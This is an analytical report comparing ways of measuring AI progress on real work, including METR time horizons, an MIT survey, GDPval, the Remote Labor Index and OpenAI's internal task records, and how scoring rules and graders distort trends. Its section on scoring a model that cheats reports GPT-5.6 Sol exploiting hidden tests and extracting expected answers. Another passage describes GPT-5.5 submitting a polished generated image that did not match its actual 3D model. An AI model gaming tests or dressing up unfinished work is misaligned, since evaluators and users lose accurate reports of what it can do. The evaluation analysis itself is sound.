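For the survey, *k* would be only about 0.1. On the survey's fitted curve, three in ten answers to five-minute cases fail, compared with fewer than five in ten answers to 24-hour cases. Whatever makes answers fail is therefore mostly present in the shortest cases. The model may overlook an instruction or misunderstand the situation, which can happen whether the work takes five minutes or a week. Mertens and colleagues also refitted their data with a formula equivalent to the Weibull curve and again found that duration had only a weak effect, so this result doesn't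 depend on their choice of formula.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Zhao shows that the success–duration curve can't establish that AI agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, although a falling hazard seems to imply it. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve.

Suppose half of the tasks at every duration are hard for an AI agent, with a half-life of ten minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The hazard is constant within each task. The agent's average success rate is 74% at ten minutes, 47% at one hour and 25% at ten hours. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, a success rate of 47% at one hour would fall to well under 1% at ten hours. The average falls much more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

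Zhao proves that such a mixture could produce any logistic success–duration curve with a slope of −2.3 or flatter, or equivalently, any curve whose 50% time horizon is at least four times its 80% horizon. The survey's curve and those of nearly all the models on METR's larger suite meet this condition. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation, but the result follows from established theorems, and demographers have known the underlying effect for decades.

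Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard within a task is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task. The curve for two successes should then be the curve for one success shifted one doubling toward shorter tasks. A larger shift would indicate a falling hazard, and a smaller one a rising hazard.

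Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with a shift reliably above one doubling. On the original suite, the shift was reliably below one doubling for five leading models. On the larger suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. In the main analysis, nine of ten leading models had a shift reliably below one doubling, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

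There is no good evidence that hazards fall within a task, and some evidence that they rise. The test assumes, among other things, that repeated attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every duration. Zhao could not verify either of these assumptions. A rising hazard could mean that mistakes compound, or that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. Researchers would have to test AI on the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations.

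The mix of task difficulties matters more to the gap between the two studies than whether the hazard rises or falls. The MIT survey covers nearly every occupation, so tasks of the same length probably differ much more in difficulty than they do in METR's suite. That variation would flatten the curve of success against task length, just as pooling weak and strong models does.

The yearly gain helps indicate how large this effect is. Greater variation in difficulty would reduce both the slope and the yearly gain, because the model of dependent steps divides both by σ. Errors in duration, or long tasks with few additional steps, would mainly reduce the slope. Frontier models in the survey have about a sixth of the slope and a quarter of the yearly gain of METR's models, assuming GPT-5's slope and a four-month doubling time for the latter. Something that reduces both numbers about fourfold could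 therefore explain most of the gap in slope, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for explanations that concern duration alone.

Several causes could fit this arithmetic. Both numbers would also shrink if the workers' judgements were noisy, or if longer answers in the survey add few steps and developers have made faster progress on software than on office work. But the arithmetic is evidence against explaining the whole gap by errors in duration or by the word limit, since neither would obviously slow the yearly gain.

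### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A success–duration curve combines how difficult a task is for AI with how well human time predicts that difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian separate the two. In their main model, every task has its own difficulty, which they infer from which AI models succeed at it, and a flexible curve relates that difficulty to human time. The model also allows for similarities between related tasks and for the tendency of repeated attempts to have the same result.

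To test the flexible curve, they divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The curve did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because of AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two are nearly the same, so the flat stretch matters for comparing older models but hardly changes the steep slope for recent ones.

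On METR's tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well overall, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship stays linear beyond the suite's 30-hour limit. If METR's newer, much longer tasks are barely more difficult than 30-hour tasks, time horizons will grow quickly without a matching gain in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian describe the MIT survey as a case in which human time predicts AI success poorly. They add that difficulty can still be a useful concept when tasks vary widely in difficulty but human time doesn't predict it. The difficulty may be unpredictable, or researchers may not have found the right predictor. In the survey, the number of conditions an answer has to satisfy, or whether it contains figures that must be exactly right, might predict difficulty better. The restaurant bills take only five minutes but contain a trap that caught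 at least one model, while a week-long planning case might contain none.

Success could therefore fall gently with task duration even if it falls steeply with difficulty, and models could be improving quickly on tasks of any one difficulty. The survey's data allow a partial check because five models answered each case. If difficulty varies widely, the five answers should pass or fail together much more often than expected from the models' average success rates. Mertens and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

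## How pass marks and graders create or hide jumps

Both groups turn each answer into a pass or a fail before they fit a curve. This step alone can make smooth progress look abrupt, as an older dispute among AI researchers about "emergent" abilities shows.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted models' test scores against the amount of computation used in training. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed close to what random guessing would give across a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it.

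*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. But the average error of such models in predicting text falls smoothly as they grow. Ganguli and colleagues compare this contrast to daily weather, which varies more than seasonal averages do.

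In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the scoring. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and the answer has *L* tokens. Then:

probability that the whole answer is right ≈ *p*^*L*

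The same formula applies to a task with *L* steps. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 98% to 99.5%, its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 13% to 61%. The table shows the same improvement under other scoring rules.

| Scoring rule for a 100-step task | 98% accuracy per step | 99.5% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pass if every step is right | 13% | 61% |
| Pass with at most one mistake | 40% | 91% |
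| Pass with at most three mistakes | 86% | 99.8% |
| Partial credit for each correct step | 98% | 99.5% |

Allowing one mistake doesn't remove the jump. Allowing three makes it look small here, but only because most of the jump happened while accuracy per step was still below 98%. Only partial credit makes the score rise as gradually as accuracy per step.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when they accepted only exact answers, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers. When they gave the models many more problems, even the small ones got some answers exactly right, so their true success rate was above zero.

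Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that was the source of many reported jumps. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model rates the correct option as the most likely, and no marks otherwise. The researchers also created "emergent" abilities in image-recognition models by counting a success only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

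Wei and colleagues had already agreed that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual gains, but they thought this explained the jumps incompletely at best, because some occurred on classification tasks that don't require a long answer. Later work partly supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that the probability a model gives the correct option is the wrong measure for multiple-choice questions, because it can rise smoothly without the model getting better at telling correct options from incorrect ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, on which jumps remain after a change of scoring rule.

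Schaeffer and colleagues show that a jump under all-or-nothing scoring is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model, though they don't deny that real jumps can happen.

### When the whole answer has to be right

All-or-nothing scoring may still be the right choice for a user. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei responds to the criticism by arguing that an exact match is what we ultimately want for many tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot for the sum of 15 and 23 has no use for an answer with one correct digit. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo argues instead for giving credit digit by digit. In the magazine's example, 376 is a much better answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34.

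Which of them is right depends on how useful a partly correct answer is. A payroll clerk who receives 100 payslips, two of them wrong, still has 98 good ones, and a rise in accuracy to 99.5% saves her a correction or two. An engineer who receives a 100-step calculation with one error may not be able to use any of it until he finds the error. For him, the rise from 13% to 61% is a real and abrupt change in what the model can do. It would also be real for the clerk if her company wanted to send out the payslips without checking them.

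Partial credit would have given the engineer some warning, because accuracy per step was improving all along. But he would have needed to know how many steps his task had and how their errors combined. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, similarly argued in Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable, because Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which measures will show abrupt improvement.

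### Three pass marks in the MIT survey

The MIT survey's main pass mark is also all-or-nothing, since an answer that needs even a minor edit fails. If the answers were long chains of steps in which any error would spoil the result, this rule should have produced a steep curve, but the curve is nearly flat. One explanation is that workers don't judge answers as exactly as a computer checks a sum. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study on whether human judgement has sharp thresholds.

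Workers in the survey scored answers from 1 to 9, so researchers can partly check the effect of the pass mark by moving it. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with pass marks of 8 and 9. The success rates and slopes in the table are for all models, and the last two columns are for frontier models.

| Pass mark | Success rate | Slope | Doubling time | Time for the failure rate to halve |
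|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (minimally sufficient) | 60% | −0.27 | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
| 8 (average worker's quality) | 49.7% | −0.26 | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
| 9 (better than an average worker's) | 27% | −0.21 | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

A stricter pass mark lowers the whole curve and makes it slightly flatter. At a pass mark of 9, the fitted success rate falls only from 34% on five-minute tasks to 23% on 24-hour tasks. A pass mark that requires only acceptable work therefore does not explain why the curve is flat.

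Workers who accepted an answer usually rated it highly. Only about 10% of all answers got exactly 7, while 27% got the top score.

The time horizon depends heavily on the pass mark. The fitted curve for all models crosses 50% at about 100 hours with a pass mark of 7, at 2.6 hours with a pass mark of 8, and at a fraction of a second with a pass mark of 9. On one-hour tasks, raising the pass mark from 7 to 9 lowers the log-odds of success by about 1.4. With a steeper slope of −2, which is typical of METR's models, the same drop would shorten the time horizon only about fivefold.

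Although the doubling time gets shorter as the pass mark rises, the failure rate takes longer to halve. The reason follows from the formula for the success–duration curve:

time for the failure rate to halve ≈ 0.69 / (yearly gain × success rate)

With a yearly gain of 0.41, this gives halving times of 2.4 years at a success rate of 70% and 4.2 years at 40%. When most answers fail, the same gain in log-odds removes a smaller share of the failures. So neither the longer halving times nor the shorter doubling times at the higher pass marks show that progress there is slower or much faster. On a one-hour task, the 2025 models lead older ones by 0.37 in log-odds at pass marks of 7 and 8 and by 0.43 at a pass mark of 9, a difference that could be due to chance.

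### When graders make mistakes

Strict scoring can create a jump, while grading errors can make a real one harder to see. Suppose graders misjudge a quarter of the good answers and a quarter of the bad ones. If 95 of 100 answers are good, graders pass about 71 of those and one of the five bad ones, for an apparent success rate of 72.5%. If only 20 are good, they pass 15 of those and 20 of the 80 bad ones, for an apparent rate of 35%. The true gap of 75 percentage points shrinks to 37.5, or from 4.3 to 1.6 in log-odds.

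This flattens the curve of success against task length, and also the curve of success over time. A model series whose true success rate rose from 10% to 90% within a year would appear to rise from 30% to 70%.

It is hard to tell how many of the MIT workers' verdicts were wrong, because almost every answer got a verdict from only one worker. But frontier models reached a fitted success rate of 79% on five-minute tasks, so workers can't have rejected more than 21% of good answers on those tasks.

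If workers misjudged 20% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a rough calculation gives a true slope of about −0.5 instead of the measured −0.27. The yearly gain for frontier models would then be about 0.8 instead of 0.41, and going from 10% to 90% success would take five or six years instead of nearly eleven. Errors in task duration might also have halved the measured slope. With both kinds of error, the true slope could be about −0.9, which is close to the pooled slope for METR's data but less than half of the −2.0 for METR's single models. The effect could be larger if workers passed many bad answers, because the limit of 21% applies only to good answers they rejected.

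A 20% error rate would also mean that frontier models really succeeded on about 98% of five-minute tasks, so the true error rate is probably lower. The researchers' precautions against careless or unqualified workers included the attention checks and dropping participants who said they lacked the information to judge the answers. For some occupations, the researchers could verify participants' work experience, and those participants' responses did not differ meaningfully from the others'.

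The attention checks provide some evidence that careless scoring hides progress. Across all models, the yearly gain is 0.34 among workers who failed one check and 0.41 among workers who failed none, a larger difference than chance would easily explain. If the first group's verdicts had simply been more random, their slope should have been flatter too, but it is almost the same, so there may be another cause. Still, the difference in yearly gain suggests that the survey somewhat understates the pace of progress.

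The order in which workers read the answers may matter too. The gap between the slopes of the survey's first wave, with a fixed order (−0.36), and its later wave, with a random order (−0.24), looks large but amounts to a few percentage points of success:

| | 5 minutes | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 72% | 51% |
| Random order | 69% | 55% |

With a fixed order, a worker's fatigue or growing strictness always affects the same positions and can look like a difference between models. The two waves may also have differed in their workers and tasks, so the order is not necessarily the cause of any difference in their results. Mertens and colleagues estimated how position affected scores and corrected the first wave for it, which changed the overall slope only from −0.27 to −0.26.

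### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Fatigue doesn't affect software tests, but they check only what their programmers thought to check. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with experts' judgments. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and tests check whether it works.

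METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. Maintainers decide which patches become part of a project. The patches came from five models and covered 95 problems. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work, without being told who or what had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. Either standards had changed or maintainers often disagree about what is good enough, and either is a reason for caution about relying on a single expert's verdict. METR corrected for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%.

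Even after this correction, the success rate was 24 percentage points higher when judged by the tests than by the maintainers. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The order of the reviews had no detectable effect.

METR also calculated 50% time horizons from both kinds of verdict. The models are in order of release.

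| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The share of patches passing the tests made one big leap and then grew steadily, while the share maintainers accepted made a smaller leap and then showed no clear trend until the last model. Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers, the stricter graders, accepted barely more of its patches. Many patches went from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality.

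These time horizons are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extend the curves beyond the data. METR is confident only that the tests make time horizons look much too long. It found weak evidence that progress is also slower when measured by the maintainers' standard. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence either way.

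The models had one attempt at each problem and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the complaints. If so, the acceptance rate could rise quickly even if the underlying model did not improve.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but correct solution. METR had maintainers review a few patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch for one of 27 problems. Where such tests are common, they limit the success rate, and a model that approaches the limit seems to stop improving.

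### Scoring a model that cheats

A model may also pass the tests without doing the task. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

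METR normally counts such attempts as failures. The time horizon depends heavily on this rule:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At a doubling time of four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. A developer who counted cheating as success for a new model but not for its predecessor could report a large jump that came entirely from the scoring.

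Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who needs the work done, because a program that only passes the tests is useless to them. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly if it couldn't cheat. Leaving out attempts that involve cheating avoids this problem but removes all data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the wording could change the time horizon too.

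METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies on the trend, so it can't be evidence that the model followed the trend.

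## What other tests of paid work show

The MIT survey limits answers to 700 words and has one worker judge each answer, which could explain both its flat curve and its slow gains. Other researchers have tested AI on paid work with complete deliverables and stricter judges, and AI companies have begun to publish how often AI succeeds at tasks from their own staff. One of these sources also shows a flat curve, but in every source that covers more than one date, success rises several times faster than in the survey.

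### Professionals compare AI work with a colleague's

For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into test tasks. The 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations. A model receives a request, usually with reference files, and must deliver a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The published scores come from 220 of the tasks, which take a person between half an hour and 100 hours, with a median of five hours. The professionals estimated these durations themselves, and colleagues checked the estimates.

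The judges, who work in the same occupation, compare unlabeled deliverables from the model and a human professional and decide which is better. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. This standard is much stricter than the MIT survey's, because acceptable work still loses if the human's work is better.

| OpenAI model | Release | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% |
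| o4-mini | April 2025 | 29.1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% |

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best of all the models tested. It matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons.

Patwardhan and colleagues describe the progress of OpenAI's frontier models as roughly linear. The largest step, 23 points from GPT-4o to o3, took eleven months, and they tested no model released in between, such as o1, so the scores can't show whether progress in that period was smooth. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the log-odds of winning rose by 1.5 in fifteen months, or about 1.2 a year, which is three times the rate in the MIT survey. Two judges agreed on only 71% of comparisons, so the true gain may be larger.

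A stricter pass mark explains much of the difference in level. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate GPT-5's losing deliverables, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If all the winning deliverables were usable, at least 82% of GPT-5's work was good enough to use. The MIT formula gives 68% for frontier models of the same period on five-hour tasks. A stricter pass mark doesn't explain the difference in pace, however, because the survey's yearly gain hardly changed when Mertens and colleagues raised their pass mark.

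Small changes outside a model, such as a new prompt, can affect its score as much as a new release. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained black squares in place of certain characters. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them got rid of the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points, more than the four-point gap between o3 and GPT-5. If a developer fixed a fault like this in a new model, scores would rise abruptly in many occupations at once, even if the new model understood the work no better than the old one.

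Although the model's win rate tripled, the effect on a professional's working time was modest. A GDPval task takes 404 minutes on average by one of the paper's measures, and reviewing a model's attempt takes 109, so trying the model first saves time only if the attempt is good enough in more than about 27% of cases. GPT-4o was below that level and made the work slower. GPT-5 was above it and reduced the expected time from 404 to about 360 minutes.

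Win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Patwardhan and colleagues plot this decline but don't fit a slope, so it is unclear whether its steepness is closer to that in the MIT survey or in METR's data. The strongest models nearly matched people in government, retail and wholesale trade, and did worse in other sectors. GDPval has five scored tasks per occupation, which is too few to detect a sudden advance in any one occupation.

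### Whole freelance projects

GPT-5 did far worse on the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test that the Center for AI Safety, a US research non-profit, developed with the data company Scale AI. The test has 240 projects, most of them past work that the researchers bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

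In one project, a client wants her engagement ring redesigned with a differently shaped stone. The AI agent gets a photograph and a table of measurements, and must produce a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in two colours of gold.

Trained evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed in over 94% of cases. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, so this figure alone is not strong evidence that the judgments are reliable.

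When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent, made by Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University article, gives GPT-5's score as 1.7%, compared with 39% on GDPval. Both tests compare AI work with a professional's, so the gap probably comes mostly from the kind of work. Much of the freelance work is visual or involves sound, and an agent has to operate specialised software to do it well.

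Scores have since risen quickly. The table uses results from the Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The numbers of projects are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent or model | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
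| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, at first scored 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its success rate would have been 14.6%, well ahead of the other models.

Some of this progress comes from changes in how the models were run. For the three newest models, the Center for AI Safety used better scaffolds and added a second agent that criticises each deliverable as a demanding client would, so that the first agent can revise it. Each project could run for up to 24 hours. The budget was $50 per project for most models but $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Without results for an older model in the new setup, we can't tell how much the setup contributed to the rise from 4.2% to 15.8%.

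### How a score near zero hides progress

The ring improved with each new model. Fable 5's is much better than earlier ones, but the Center for AI Safety still considers it unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone are crudely rounded. Fable 5's ring and a far worse one both fall short of the pass mark, so both count as failures.

A score near zero can therefore stay almost the same while the work gets much better. The next table shows a series of models, each one unit of log-odds better than the last.

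| Log-odds | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Projects out of 240 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 29 | 65 | 120 |

The first improvement adds about two or three successful projects, which could easily be luck, while the last adds 55. Someone who watched only the success rate would conclude that a breakthrough followed a period of no progress, although the pace of improvement was constant.

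Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this problem. Their evaluators compare each agent with a professional, but they also compare two agents' work on the same project and decide which is closer to completing it. The researchers use these decisions to calculate Elo scores, like those used in chess. A difference of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated agent, so the Elo scale is a log-odds scale in different units. Elo scores showed that models were already improving steadily at launch, even though all of them were failing almost every project.

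The rise is also fast in log-odds, so the arithmetic of small percentages can't fully explain it. Going from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months is a gain of 2.0 in log-odds, or roughly 3 a year. The 2.5% is based on only six successful projects, so chance alone leaves a range of about 1.7 to 4.3 a year. An unknown part of the gain came from the better setup. The step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 adds 0.7 in log-odds, about as much as the step from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, even though it is almost twice as large in percentage points.

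A different judge could have made this rise look much larger. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center set the judge's threshold so that four earlier models passed about 3% of the time, as they had with human evaluators.

| | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
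| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

If only the automated judge had scored the projects, success would have seemed to increase sixfold within a generation of models. Newer models are better at producing work that looks finished, and a judge that can't use the software properly wrongly counts it as a success. For example, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom in 3D and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. Only a judge who opens the 3D file can notice the mismatch.

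### A flat curve without a word limit

The Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken a person and found that the models' success rates were flat or rose slightly with duration. It concluded that time horizons don't suit this kind of work. Transcribing music takes a skilled person little time, but the models still can't do it, while they can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

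This is important evidence on the dispute between MIT FutureTech and METR. Short answers and the lack of computer work could have flattened the survey's curve, but they can't have flattened this one. The agents worked on a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs and had to deliver everything the client had ordered.

A rough calculation suggests that Fable 5's curve doesn't look flat just by chance, despite the small number of successes. Project durations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and their median and mean imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 in base-10 logarithms. With 38 successes among 240 projects, the standard error of Fable 5's slope is then about 0.3. A slope near zero is therefore compatible with the survey's −0.27 but not with the −2.0 typical of METR's models.

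Flat curves thus seem to be a feature of varied work rather than of short answers. This supports the idea that tasks of the same length differ so much in other ways that length matters little. Longer projects could still be harder for AI within a single kind of work, because the long projects in the collection may more often be of a kind that suits the models.

### Finding out what the job is

The tasks in both tests come with a clear description and the necessary files. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on such tests rise. But they argue that even very high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained. Patwardhan and colleagues found evidence for this in their own benchmark. When they cut the instructions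 to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Epoch AI has since tried models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, where part of the task is to gather the context. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of criteria. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including newer versions of both, and none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

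An editor at Epoch who looked only at the employee standard would see no success so far, and might one day see several tasks meet it in a single release. The partial scores make such a change less surprising, but they don't show how hard the remaining third of the criteria is to meet.

### Success rates from work inside AI companies

OpenAI's records, in which success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026, come from work that its researchers wanted done. OpenAI's first report on the subject, in September, says that an AI system classifies the outcome of each session, and it leaves out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. The automated evaluation that went wrong on freelance projects also used a model as the judge, but here the model can often use evidence of what happened afterwards.

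In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention, so counting those as successes more than doubles the success rate. The rate of success without help could therefore rise quickly just because agents no longer need a small correction on tasks they were already close to completing.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares these records with METR's trend. He estimates an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, after adjusting upward for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google, which published similar data for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model, is about nine minutes. He finds a 33-fold gap between index-based estimates and OpenAI's horizon, and a 41-fold gap for Google.

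Part of that gap comes from differences in the workers' expertise. METR's durations are for a capable newcomer, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's durations are for specialists, the remaining gap is only three- to fourfold, or about two doublings.

Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon also grows far more slowly than METR's. This holds at 80% success, but at 50% the two grew at a similar pace. Agents became much more likely to succeed at tasks of several hours without becoming much more reliable on short ones. This is evidence against the idea that agents quickly reach near-certain success, but not against the idea that they go quickly from rarely succeeding to succeeding about half the time.

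An obvious reply to Naam is that researchers give agents harder tasks as the models improve, so agents can fail about as often as before even if they have become more capable. OpenAI's September report supports this reply: it found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. Comparing tasks of the same length only partly solves the problem, because a three-hour task in October may be more demanding than a three-hour task in March.

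But the choice of tasks can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's November report gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. If researchers at first delegated only code for running models, and later switched two fifths of their requests to monitoring, average success would rise from 25% to about 47% with no improvement in the agents.

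This example is made up, but the actual mix of tasks changed in the same direction. Technical help and monitoring were among the categories of agent use that grew most noticeably between January and August. iXBT also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. We therefore can't say whether the recorded rise is too high or too low. OpenAI could find out by running its March models on a sample of October's tasks.

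### The pace compared

The table compares the three sources that have results for more than one date. The yearly gain in log-odds is 0.41 in the MIT survey and between 1.2 and 1.9 in METR's tests. In the freelance projects, success depends little on project length, as in the survey, but rises at least as fast as in METR's tests. If a yearly gain of 3 continued, freelance projects of every length would go from 10% to 90% success in about a year and a half. That would be a rising tide in the MIT sense because it would be broad, but workers would have little time to prepare. The highest success rate so far is 15.8%, so this projection is almost entirely extrapolation.

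| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | OpenAI's internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Professional deliverables, median 5 hours | Freelance projects, median 11.5 hours | AI research tasks from its own staff |
| Judge | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators | AI classifier |
| Pass mark | Better than a professional's work | As good as a professional's work and acceptable to a client | Task completed without help |
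| Slope | Negative, size not reported | Zero or slightly positive | About −2.3 in March, −1.5 in October |
| Largest step between tested models | 23 points, GPT-4o to o3 | 7.5 points, Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | Reported by month, not by model |
| Yearly gain in log-odds | About 1.2 | About 3 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

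## Whether successive models depart suddenly from the trend

Yearly gains are averages, so a single exceptional model could account for most of a year's gain. A jump between releases occurs when a new model's result differs from the earlier trend by more than measurement error.

A new model's gain has to be compared with the trend, because in a series that grows exponentially the latest step is usually the largest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours. That release added more hours than all earlier models since GPT-2 combined, but the same is true of any release that more than doubles the horizon.

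The time between releases matters too. With a doubling time of four months, a model that comes out a year after its predecessor should have eight times the horizon without any jump. Measuring the jump in doublings allows for this:

size of jump = log2(new horizon / old horizon) − months between releases / doubling time in months

A lasting change of pace can look the same at first. In this made-up example, a new model comes out every four months, and the numbers are time horizons in hours.

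| Month | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every four months | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| One jump at month 8 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Doubling every two months from month 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |

At month 8, the second and third series are both one doubling above the steady trend, so only later releases can distinguish a jump from a change of pace. After a jump, growth returns to the old rate from a higher level, but after a change of pace, the gap above the steady trend keeps widening.

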